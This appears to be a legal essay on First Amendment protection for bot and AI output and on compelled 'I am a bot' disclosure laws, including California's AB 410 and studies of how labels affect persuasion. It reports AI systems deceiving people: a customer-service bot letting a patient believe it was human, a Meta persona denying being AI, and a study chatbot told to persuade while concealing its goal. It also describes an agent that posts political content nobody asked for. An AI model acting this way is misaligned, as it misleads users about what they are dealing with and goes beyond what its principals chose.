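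Some valuable projects fall between the two. The political scientist Kevin Munger built Twitter bots that replied to people who had used a racist slur, reminding them that such language hurts real people. Some of the bots appeared to be black men and others white men, with different numbers of followers. Lamo and Calo report that use of the slur fell most sharply after a rebuke from a bot that appeared to be a white man with many followers. A label would probably have spoiled the experiment, because the value of the results depended on the bots passing as people. The artist's argument applies to bots that leave their nature open for the audience to ponder, so it doesn't cover Munger's. A researcher would need a separate argument based on the value of the knowledge.

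### Whose words they are

Only a speaker can claim an author's right to leave something out. The Constitution gives software no rights of its own, so the claim depends on finding a person whose speech the bot carries. That is easier when the person decided more of the message in advance.

A scripted bot is the simplest case. The earthquake bot's programmer chose the magnitude that triggers a post and the post's form. The law professor Tim Wu, whom Lamo and Calo quote, compares such a program to a book or a canvas, a medium through which its author communicates. Wu would not extend protection to software that only performs a function, such as a car alarm or a mapping program. The haiku bot is a little harder because its programmer cannot know which posts it will pick. Lamo and Calo think this distance between programmer and output should not affect protection.

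A newspaper columnist might tune a language model on thirty years of her columns and let it answer readers. She hasn't written the answers and may never see them. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) conclude in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that when individuals or small groups carefully craft a model to reflect their own views, it may well be a conduit for their ideas. They are less sure about general-purpose models. An AI company selects training data and rewards some answers over others, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets procedures. But a company's hiring and spending also influence what it says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions.

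The legal scholar Dan Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people find meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues answer that AI text, unlike clouds, is designed to be understood. Their answer shows that the text is meaningful, but not that any particular person meant it.

Speech is hardest to attribute to a human when a bot chooses its own subject and words. Microsoft did not program its chatbot Tay to use hateful language, but Tay was producing it within hours of interacting with Twitter users. Another Twitter bot surprised its creator by threatening a fashion show in Amsterdam, and the police investigated. Law professor Stuart Benjamin would protect most algorithmic speech because a human mind lies behind it, but not when a machine acts so independently that its makers no longer direct the substance of what it communicates.

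Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same problem in her concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reproduces the concurrence in *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision, even when the algorithm does most of the deleting. An algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like might be different. Barrett also asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" to remove hateful content and the AI works out what counts as hateful.

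Barrett left that question open, and it was about selecting other people's posts rather than writing new ones. But three other justices expressed similar doubts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, concludes that protection should depend on how closely a machine's decisions reflect human ones (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*).

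Several scholars would go further than Barrett and exclude much AI output from protection. Lawrence Lessig argues that speech should not count as its creators' own if no individual meaningfully programmed its substance in advance. On that view, the earthquake bot's posts would still count as its creators' speech, but a freely writing agent's would not. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that the output of a system like ChatGPT is not the speech of its makers or its users, and that the system has no rights to assert. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a test they call speech certainty, under which people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it. The makers of a machine-learning system can't be certain what it will produce, so its output fails the test.

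Speech certainty gives a fairly clear answer, but it is hard to reconcile with art that relies on chance. A poet who draws words from a hat and reads them aloud as they come does not know what the poem will say, yet few people would conclude that the state may therefore censor the poem.

### What listeners' rights can and cannot protect

Volokh and colleagues think courts might not need to find a human speaker, because readers also have rights. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans tell the post office if they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign governments sending the mail. Similarly, a state may not stop people from reading Aristotle, even though he has no First Amendment rights. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a state could not forbid chatbots to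 criticise the government or discuss abortion. They cite Cass Sunstein as taking a similar view about listeners, so he is not entirely on the sceptical side with Lessig.

Lessig replies with Bluman v. FEC (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreign citizens, even though some Americans would presumably have wanted to hear them. Listeners' interest in speech is therefore not always enough to protect it. Volokh and colleagues attribute that result to special rules about foreigners taking part in elections, which seems right, since Lamont protected even foreign governments' propaganda.

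The listener argument is strong against censorship but much weaker as a defense of hiding that a speaker is a bot. A reader's right to receive a chatbot's opinion of the mayor does not include a right to be mistaken about its source, and most readers would lose nothing from a label. The followers of the art account are an exception, because they want the uncertainty. Otherwise, the interests that protect the text give an operator little reason to object to a label, and some readers would cite those same interests to demand one. Volokh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some disclosure requirements may be constitutional because of the special nature of AI speech.

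The human speaker therefore still matters, and Volokh and colleagues suggest that this speaker can be the AI's user instead of its maker. People use AI to edit drafts, fill gaps and do research for what they later publish. Federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public because the recording lets the person who made it tell others what happened. People can speak by using a camera, even though it has no opinions of its own. If a language model is a similar tool, the person who uses it to write a post can claim the post as their own speech, including the choice of what to leave out. The comparison is strongest when that person chose the subject and read the result.

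### What courts have decided

The leading American case on whether chatbot output is speech ended without an answer. Megan Garcia's son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, Character Technologies, which asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

Her lawyers argued that words are not speech unless a human intends to communicate something by them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* describes the precedent they cited, an appeals court decision about a talking cat called Blackie. The court doubted that Blackie had any right to free speech, and joked that if he did, he could "clearly speak for himself". The company's lawyers called the comparison misplaced.

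In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead. She wrote that the company had compared chatbots with other protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. She added the words "at this stage", according to an account published by Middle Tennessee State University, which runs a First Amendment encyclopedia. She left the question undecided, although Courthouse News reported that she had ruled that language models are not speech. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output.

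The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE called the protection of AI output an issue with "profound implications for free speech". No appeals court ruled on the issue, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled, according to a later order in the case (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026).

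Commentators still disagree about Conway's doubts. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, calls the remark about strung-together words an error "in the teeth of law and logic", and warns that a government free to control AI output could make chatbots refuse to discuss whatever embarrasses it. Barthold adds that calling a chatbot a product does not change this, since a book is a product too. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* takes the other side, relying on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others that describes a language model as stitching together pieces of text without communicative intent. That description may be a reason to deny that the model is a speaker, but it does not cover the intent of a person who asks the model for a leaflet and then hands it out.

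As of July 2026, the same article reports, courts had given no definitive guidance. Three other disputes from that year come near the question:

- In Florida, a widow is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that she says ChatGPT helped to plan. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
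- In Minnesota, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a law against AI tools that undress people in pictures. The court had not reached the First Amendment question by September, because it objected to xAI's having waited almost three months to sue, as Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) explains.
- In San Jose, a federal court treated a platform's decisions to block posts as protected and its recommendations as unprotected. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the distinction, which concerns choosing among posts and not writing them.

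Even if a court ruled that chatbot output isn't speech, laws requiring bot labels would still be subject to the First Amendment. Breakfast cereal isn't speech, but a law that makes the manufacturer print facts on the box still compels the manufacturer to say something. The chatbot's operator would, however, lose the argument that the label interferes with the operator's own message.

### Four accounts

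Suppose the retired teacher who criticises the mayor writes a week's posts on Sunday and has software publish them at set times. The teacher wrote every word, so a person is clearly speaking. Labelling the account as automated would correctly describe how the posts are timed but mislead readers about who wrote them. Fear of retaliation and privacy are still reasons to protect the teacher's name, but they are weak objections to such a label. The author's interest in controlling content applies in full, and so does the wish to be judged on the argument, because the label would make readers discount the teacher's opinions as a machine's. California's AB 410, as introduced, probably did not cover this account. But it applied to automated accounts whose "actions or posts" were substantially not the result of a human being, and a prosecutor could argue that software performs every act of posting.

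A nurse who wants to expose false billing at her hospital anonymously may need to disguise how she writes, because her managers have years of her emails and might recognise her style. She could draft each post herself, have a language model rewrite it in flat prose, check that the facts are still right, and publish it under an invented name.

Her position under AB 410, as introduced, is uncertain. Its definition of a bot also included automated accounts whose posts are substantially "the result of generative artificial intelligence", and her sentences roughly fit that description. She could argue that an account she runs by hand is not automated. If she loses that argument, she can either write in her own style and risk being recognised, or attach a label that may lead readers to dismiss an eyewitness as a bot.

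All the reasons for protecting anonymity apply to the nurse, including fear of retaliation, which rarely supports a bot operator's claim. The label doesn't name her, but it penalises the method she uses to avoid being named. She is also plainly the speaker, since she supplied the facts and approved the wording. Her claim would weaken if the model added details she had not witnessed and she left them in. If she uses an AI company's servers, the company may hold her original drafts, so the disguise protects her better from her managers than from an investigator with a subpoena.

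The case for concealment is much weaker when one person owns a thousand generated personas, each with its own name, job and political grievances. This is true even if the owner wrote the instructions carefully and holds every opinion the accounts express. Privacy and fear of retaliation can still justify withholding the owner's name, but a bot label would not reveal it. The personas give readers false information as well as withholding true information. Three authors shared one name in the Federalist Papers, and readers could still weigh their arguments. When one author uses a thousand names, it appears to readers that many people agree, and on political questions that apparent agreement is itself an argument. Readers cannot judge that argument on its merits if the automation is hidden.

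The number of speakers also matters to officials. Lamo and Calo describe bots that flood government agencies with duplicate comments until nobody can review them, as happened when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. An author's right to control content does not easily extend to inventing members of the public. The bots' owner could perhaps defend the personas as satire or fiction if readers were meant to recognize that they were invented.

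Finally, suppose the owner of a bakery tells an AI agent to bring in more customers, and the agent decides by itself to open an account and blame the mayor for the lack of parking. The owner did not choose the topic, the words or the omission of a label. Nobody exercised an author's control, so there is no authorial choice to protect. Nor did anyone want readers to consider the argument without prejudice. The owner may well want to keep her name out of a quarrel with the mayor, for privacy or for fear of losing business, but a bot label would not reveal it. Readers can assert a right to receive the posts, but again, that does not give anyone a right to hide their source.

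The law could still hold the baker responsible for the agent's posts. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking statute a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent, though it can be hard to say which person. Masnick, Frye and Cushing discuss the ruling in *negligence*, a collection of Techdirt articles. Elsewhere, the law holds people responsible for words they didn't author, though it might seem unfair to blame the baker without granting the rights of a speaker. An employer, for example, can be liable for what a salesman tells a customer without having chosen or even known the words.

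At a panel in Washington reported by NetCaucus (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought chatbots clearly involve speech interests but treated agents that act in the world as an open question. The baker's own position could change quickly if she finds the posts, agrees with them and decides to leave them up without a label. A person would then have adopted the message and chosen what to omit, so she could begin to make the argument that the agent could not make for her.

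## When the state may compel a speaker to say "I am a bot"

The baker can object to a law that makes her add a sentence to her AI agent's posts, even if she cannot claim those posts as her own speech. The First Amendment permits a lot of compelled speech, but how strong a reason the state needs depends on what the speaker is doing. Courts may apply different tests to a bot that sells bread, a bot that campaigns against the mayor and a bot that writes haiku.

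### True statements count too

In the 1980s North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell people, before asking for a donation, what percentage of the money they had collected over the previous twelve months had gone to charity. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Riley v. National Federation of Blind* (1988). Justice William Brennan wrote that forcing people to say something they would otherwise leave out "necessarily alters the content of the speech". The Court therefore treated the rule as content-based and applied a test close to strict scrutiny.

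North Carolina argued that it was requiring only a statement of fact. Brennan replied with an imaginary law that makes anyone who supports a government project begin every speech with the average cost overrun on similar projects. Even if the figure were accurate and useful, the law would burden the speaker. He added that small or unpopular charities, which usually depend on paid fundraisers, would have to announce their high costs at the door, while charities using their own staff would not. A donor might close the door on hearing the percentage. North Carolina could instead publish the fundraisers' financial reports itself and prosecute any who lied.

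Much of this applies to a bot label, which is also a true statement that may end the conversation. But a footnote in the same opinion helps the state. In it, Brennan wrote that the First Amendment would allow North Carolina to require fundraisers to disclose "unambiguously" that they were professionals. Like a bot label, "I am a paid fundraiser" puts the speaker in a category without giving a name. The footnote is probably the closest the Supreme Court has come to approving a bot label. Eleven years later, however, in the Colorado badge case, the Court left open whether a state could make petition circulators wear a badge saying that they were paid.

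Justice Antonin Scalia refused to join the footnote. He called it dictum, a remark on a question the case did not raise, and he thought it was wrong. He argued that donors already assume the person asking for money is paid, and that a volunteer will mention being a volunteer as a selling point, so silence misleads hardly anyone. In his view, a state may punish particular deceptions but may not make everybody disclose in advance.

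Scalia's objection is weaker when applied to bots. Many people still assume that an account that chats like a person is a person, so a bot that doesn't disclose what it is can mislead them. Humans can't solve the problem by announcing that they are human, because a bot can make the same claim. His objection would be stronger if people came to assume that an account was software unless told otherwise.

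The footnote's reasoning doesn't extend easily to most haiku bots, which don't solicit anything. A fundraiser asks strangers for money, so they have an obvious reason to want to know who profits.

Defenders of bot laws sometimes dismiss *Riley* too quickly. *I Smell a Bot*, a student comment in the Houston Law Review on California's 2018 law, distinguishes the case by saying that North Carolina sought the names of potential donors, which is more intrusive than requiring a bot label. In fact, the state required fundraisers to disclose the percentage of donations they passed on to charity. The footnote on professional status is a better answer to *Riley*.

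### Bots that sell

Advertisers have much less freedom to leave facts out. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised his services to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and many people don't know that fees and costs are different. Ohio disciplined him partly for this omission.

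In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. Justice Byron White reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a particular fact. The case therefore set a lenient test. Ohio did not need a survey to prove that people would misunderstand the advertisement, nor did it have to choose the least restrictive rule or address every part of the problem at once.

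All this helps a state that wants to require labels on sales bots. The state can rely on the common-sense point that customers may mistake a fluent chatbot for an employee. A seller can't defeat the law by showing that the law doesn't cover other kinds of deception.

If a court declined to use the Zauderer test, it would probably apply the test from Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission (1980), which requires a regulation of commercial speech to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A one-line label on a shop's chatbot should also pass this test. Lamo and Calo compare such a label to the Federal Trade Commission's rule on paid endorsements and doubt that it would detract much from a seller's message.

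A sales label could still fail in court if the legislature wrote it badly. National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (NIFLA, 2018) concerned two notices that California required from pregnancy centres. One required licensed clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply the Zauderer test to this notice partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Stenz (2019) observes in *The Demise of Zauderer* that other courts had asked only whether the required statement was true.

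The second notice is closer to a bot label because it required unlicensed centres to state a fact about themselves, that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court struck this notice down as well. It did not decide whether the Zauderer test applied, because the notice failed even that test. California had not shown that the harm was more than hypothetical. Even a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry the 29-word notice, and some centres would have had to print it in as many as thirteen languages. A legislature that wants bot labels should therefore collect some evidence of confusion and allow sellers to use a short label.

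The wording of the disclosure also matters. Lamo and Calo describe how two federal appeals courts disagreed over graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The Sixth Circuit accepted the warnings as information, but the D.C. Circuit thought they made the companies tell customers not to smoke. "This is an automated assistant" is information, while "Automated assistants may manipulate you" looks more like the warnings that the D.C. Circuit rejected.

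"I am a bot" can also be inaccurate if software only sends what a person wrote, as with the retired teacher's posts. The lenient Zauderer test does not cover false statements, so a state that defines bots broadly could be unable to rely on it in such cases.

California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined and dealt with categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the trial judge accepted that these reports "are not advertisements" but applied the Zauderer test, following two other appeals courts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that the reports were non-commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges explained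 that otherwise almost any disclosure by a business about its activities would count as commercial.

Chatbots that companies sell are a hard case. A chatbot's answer to a subscriber's question about abortion is not an advertisement, but "you are talking to software" is a plain fact about the service the subscriber bought. A court could go either way, and a state would be safer requiring the label at the point of sale or sign-up than during a political conversation.

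The lenient Zauderer test may change. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2024 that the Court "should reconsider Zauderer", and AEI, a conservative think tank, noted this with approval. For now, a requirement to put a short, accurate label on a bot that sells things would very probably survive a court challenge.

### Bots that campaign

In elections, the state has a stronger interest, but the speech it burdens also has more protection. California could ask for exacting scrutiny, the test the Court used when it upheld the disclaimers in *Citizens United*. A challenger would rely on *McIntyre* and *Riley* to ask for a stricter test.

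The Fourth Circuit's *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) shows that even exacting scrutiny, the easier test, can be hard to pass. After the 2016 election, Maryland extended its campaign-finance rules to websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors. A site that carried a political advertisement had to publish within 48 hours who had bought it, who controlled the buyer and how much the buyer had paid, and keep further records for state inspectors. Newspapers sued. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson described strict scrutiny as "virtually impossible to satisfy, while exacting scrutiny is merely difficult". The court did not decide which of the two applied, because the law, as applied to the newspapers, failed even exacting scrutiny.

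Maryland's first problem was that it placed the duty on the publisher. Candidates want to win, so they will put up with some paperwork to advertise, but a website that earns the same money from shoe advertisements may stop carrying political ones, as Google did in Maryland.

Maryland's law was also poorly suited to its stated purpose of preventing foreign interference. The state admitted that Russian operatives had worked mainly through unpaid posts, which the law did not cover, and it could not identify a single foreign-sourced political advertisement that had ever run on a news site.

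California's 2018 bot law does better on both points because it puts the duty to disclose on the person who uses the bot and covers unpaid posts. But foreign interference is still a poor justification for it. An intelligence agency that breaks other American laws is unlikely to label its bots, and labels do little to limit the number of accounts. Lamo and Calo warn that courts could strike down a law if its remedy is too poorly matched to the harm.

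A state could better argue that voters should know when an apparent fellow citizen is a program. The Supreme Court accepted informing voters as a sufficient reason to require disclosure in Citizens United but rejected it in McIntyre. A bot label discloses less than the rule in either case required because it leaves out the speaker's name. *I Smell a Bot* compares the bot to a puppet that must "acknowledge its strings, not point at the puppet master". The comment predicts that the 2018 law would survive a facial challenge, partly because the law applies only to people who intend to mislead, but accepts that some bot users might win as-applied challenges.

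The scope of an election law is also hard to define. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ban on "political" clothing at polling places because officials had no workable way to decide what was political. The mayor's critic may post about potholes for three years before the mayor stands for re-election. Lamo and Calo think that protecting elections can justify a label on bots engaged specifically in electioneering, but that a state would need another reason to require labels on other political bots.

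Courts have also begun to consider labels on AI-generated election material. In 2024 California restricted deceptive AI content about candidates and required a label on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement, challenged the law. In October 2024 a federal trial judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in Kohls v. Bonta. The label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, and Mendez found that on Kohls's video it would fill the screen and obscure the joke. He left the labelling rule for audio-only material in place until August 2025, when he struck down the statute.

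Those rulings show the risks of poor design more than they settle whether the state may require bot labels. A label in an account's profile does not cover up a joke. The Kohls law also went well beyond labels by letting people sue over the content itself.

A law requiring campaigns to put a short label on their automated accounts before an election would probably survive exacting scrutiny. It might well fail under strict scrutiny, because a challenger could argue that punishing actual deception would restrict less speech. The result is least certain for a lone resident who builds a bot to criticise the mayor. She spends little and no candidate backs her, so her case looks more like McIntyre's than Citizens United's.

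### Recorded voices on the telephone

Telephone law has dealt with automated speakers for decades. In California, when an automatic dialling machine places a call, the live person who opens it must identify the organisation and disclose any artificial voice, and must also ask whether the listener agrees to hear the recording, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The rule applies because a machine is making the call, whatever the call is about.

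Federal appeals courts have upheld restrictions on automated calls. In Van Bergen v. Minnesota (1995), a candidate for governor wanted to use a machine to call people and invite them to political meetings. The Eighth Circuit upheld a Minnesota law that required a live operator to get the listener's consent first. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's restrictions a year later in Bland v. Fessler. Both courts thought the state had a significant interest in protecting people from intrusive calls at home.

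In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 statute that generally requires prior consent for calls using artificial voices. The ruling came soon after New Hampshire residents received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice encouraged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 410. It covers honest callers as well as fraudulent ones. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the commission's reading of the statute. A defendant can therefore still argue that a cloned voice isn't artificial, though a judge seems unlikely to agree.

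The telephone rules are the closest existing model for a bot label, especially for voice agents such as Duplex. They show that a state may single out automation and may even require a person to introduce the machine. The analogy is weaker for written posts. The telephone cases rest on intrusion, since a ringing phone interrupts people and they have to answer it to find out who is calling. A post in a social media feed doesn't intrude in this way. Most arguments for bot labels rest on deception instead, so a state can't justify labels on written posts by citing the telephone cases alone.

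South Carolina banned most automated sales and political calls but left other calls alone. The Fourth Circuit struck down this law in Cahaly v. LaRosa (2015). The law was content-based because it singled out two subjects, and the state had not shown that political calls disturbed people more than other calls did. The court said that requiring callers to identify themselves was one less restrictive alternative. The Ninth Circuit rejected a Montana law for similar reasons in 2019, although the Seventh Circuit had upheld Indiana's broader law in 2017. A legislature might conclude from these cases that it should regulate either all robocalls or none.

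### One rule for all bots, or several

That conclusion would push a legislature towards a blanket bot law, which Lamo and Calo think is the wrong choice. They describe a dilemma. A law that requires every bot to identify itself arguably regulates the manner of speech rather than its content. To survive on that basis, it must be content-neutral, be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, and leave speakers ample other ways to communicate. A blanket law has trouble with the tailoring requirement because consumer protection justifies labeling the shop's chatbot and election integrity justifies labeling the campaign's, but neither justifies labeling the earthquake bot.

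The legislature would need a separate reason for each setting, producing "a sort of Frankenstein's monster of government interests", and another reason whenever somebody invented a new use for bots. A label on the art account would probably also fail the requirement that the law leave speakers other ways to communicate.

The state has clearer reasons for a law limited to sales and votes, but such a law is content-based, so the state must defend it as compelled speech in each setting. Lamo and Calo still recommend this approach.

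The robocall cases do not really answer the objections to a blanket bot disclosure law. A blanket rule fits robocalls well because every unwanted call disturbs the peace of the home, but bots have no single effect of that kind. The blanket law's main advantage is that it applies whatever subject the speaker has chosen. *Riley* makes that advantage doubtful, because under that opinion compelling a sentence itself changes the content of the speech.

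The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by contrast, viewed AB 410 as content-neutral. It noted that the bill would let a bot talk about anything if it disclosed that it was a bot. It also quoted a 2018 decision in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, said that disclosure requirements are not inherently content-based and that courts routinely uphold them. That decision is weak support because it concerned donor lists that charities filed with New York's attorney general, and such a filing does not add words to a speaker's message. Three years later, the Supreme Court struck down California's version of the donor rule in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta.

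*I Smell a Bot* suggests a way around the dilemma. California could drop the part of its 2018 law about votes and extend the commercial part to bots that earn money by attracting clicks. Many political hoaxes exist to sell advertising, so the law would still cover them without mentioning politics. This would be harder in practice, because newspapers also earn some of their money from clicks, and a court that followed *X Corp.* would be unlikely to treat a newspaper's political posts as commercial speech just because they bring in readers.

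A law about sales loses little by being content-based, because laws on commercial speech face easier tests. The choice between a narrow law and a neutral one is really difficult for laws about votes, which lose more by being content-based.

### The dispute over AB 410

California's AB 410 would have imposed a blanket disclosure requirement. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), so its supporters and critics never tested their arguments in court.

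The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that there is a "strong case" for an important government interest in letting people know whether they are talking to a human or a machine, in almost any context where they could reasonably be wrong. It quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that computers are gaining command of language, which gives them access to institutions from banks to temples. Assemblymember Lori Wilson, the bill's author, said Californians have a right to know "who—or what" they are dealing with online.

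The committee also thought that generative AI had weakened the objections. Its 2018 analysis of California's much narrower bot law had raised significant First Amendment concerns because bots then mostly delivered messages that programmers had written, which newer bots often don't do. The committee expected the amended bill to cover bots that operate without human oversight and are less closely connected to anyone's speech. It still conceded that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the law would affect that person's rights.

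According to the committee, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected partly because it saw no significant interest in labelling every chatbot. The group pointed out that some chatbots deliver "the speech of natural persons processed through a computer program", for example when a company has written all the answers in advance, and that humans also code the more sophisticated ones.

Amendments addressed part of this objection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, by July 2025 the bill covered only accounts and applications whose output came substantially from generative AI, so it would not have applied to a program that retrieved prewritten answers. The committee had received no timely opposition by then, and Microsoft supported the bill. But narrowing the definition of a bot does not give the state an interest that justifies compelled disclosure in every setting.

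The evidence before the two committees was mostly about bots that lied. A Bland AI customer-service bot, playing the role of a dermatologist's office, agreed to let a patient believe it was human. A Meta character named Max, based on the chef Roy Choi, told a WIRED reporter "No AI here", although the app displayed a notice that its messages were AI-generated. These incidents are good reasons to prohibit false answers, but weaker reasons to require a label on a bot that has never claimed to be human.

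The California State Association of Psychiatrists warned that people seeking psychiatric support online could mistake an undisclosed bot for a person who understands them, and might put off getting real care. A person can suffer this harm even if the bot says nothing false. But the harm arises in a particular setting, and a legislature could write a rule for that setting.

The general interest is most convincing in private conversation. People decide how much to confide, and how long to spend consoling or arguing with someone, partly on the assumption that the other party is a person. If they are wrong, they lose something even if the bot never claims to be human. Someone who reads an automated haiku, by contrast, confides nothing and loses only a few seconds. A duty limited to bots that converse with individuals would therefore fit the interest much better than one that also covers public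 posts.

Precedent makes the broader duty hard to defend. In both *Riley* and *McIntyre*, the Supreme Court refused to let a state compel a statement merely because the audience might find it useful. A blanket law would probably fail strict scrutiny, since a state could punish deceptive bots or require truthful answers instead. The result under intermediate scrutiny is harder to predict. The state would have a fair chance of defending the duty in conversations, but a poor chance for art and automated notices that deceive nobody.

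The form of the lawsuit could matter as much as the level of scrutiny. A facial challenge would be hard to win because the law could validly be applied to many shops and call centres. A court might well leave the law standing and exempt speakers one at a time. The artist behind an account like @MagicRealismBot would then have a strong claim to an exemption, but would have to go to court to get it, and would probably have to answer in public the question the work was meant to leave open.

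## What disclosure does to the people who see it

A court reviewing a bot label will ask how well the label serves the state's purpose. The label might correct someone's mistaken belief that they are dealing with a person. It might also make a bot less persuasive, or stop one operator with many accounts from passing for a crowd. Researchers have run many experiments on mistaken beliefs and on persuasion, but hardly any on false crowds.

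### Correcting a mistaken belief

When people are unsure who wrote a message, they usually believe a label that tells them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Among participants who saw no author, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Among those told that it came from an "expert AI model", 94.6% believed it. Among those falsely told that a human policy expert had written it, 89.3% believed that too, which is a reason to treat a bot that claims to be human more harshly than one that says nothing.

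A label adds little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI campaigning for a policy. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of every group said they had talked to a chatbot, including the group that saw no label. In that unlabelled group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. The researchers caution that labels may be more useful in social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what produced a post.

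Both teams paid people to look at a screen. Gausen and colleagues warn that in ordinary use, people get used to on-screen indicators and stop noticing them.

A label can also replace one mistake with another. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that people distrust headlines with this label even when they are true or human-made, because they assume that AI did all the work. The nurse who reports false billing and has a language model disguise her style would face the same problem.

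### Reducing persuasion

Knowing that a message came from a machine seems to do little to make it less persuasive. The messages that Gallegos and colleagues used raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling them as AI-generated changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

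This experiment has some limits. It could miss an effect much smaller than three points, it used policies on which few people had firm views, and it used the label "expert AI model", which is more flattering than "bot".

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a plainer label and a live conversation. They instructed their chatbot to persuade people with facts and to hide that aim. It raised support by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The results rule out a label effect of more than about 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points in another group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

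Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. In ordinary life, someone who sees the label can close the window, so the experiment can't measure any protection that comes from people refusing to talk to bots.

A much larger project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why labels have so little effect. In its four experiments, with 6,923 people, AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In one experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation per person by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were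 talking to a human or an AI, or ask them to guess, so the results do not show what effect a label would have had.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster, than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to their length and speed. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and a disclosure label doesn't remove any of those claims. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months.

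By contrast, the 3,160 participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know its purpose. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, those would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

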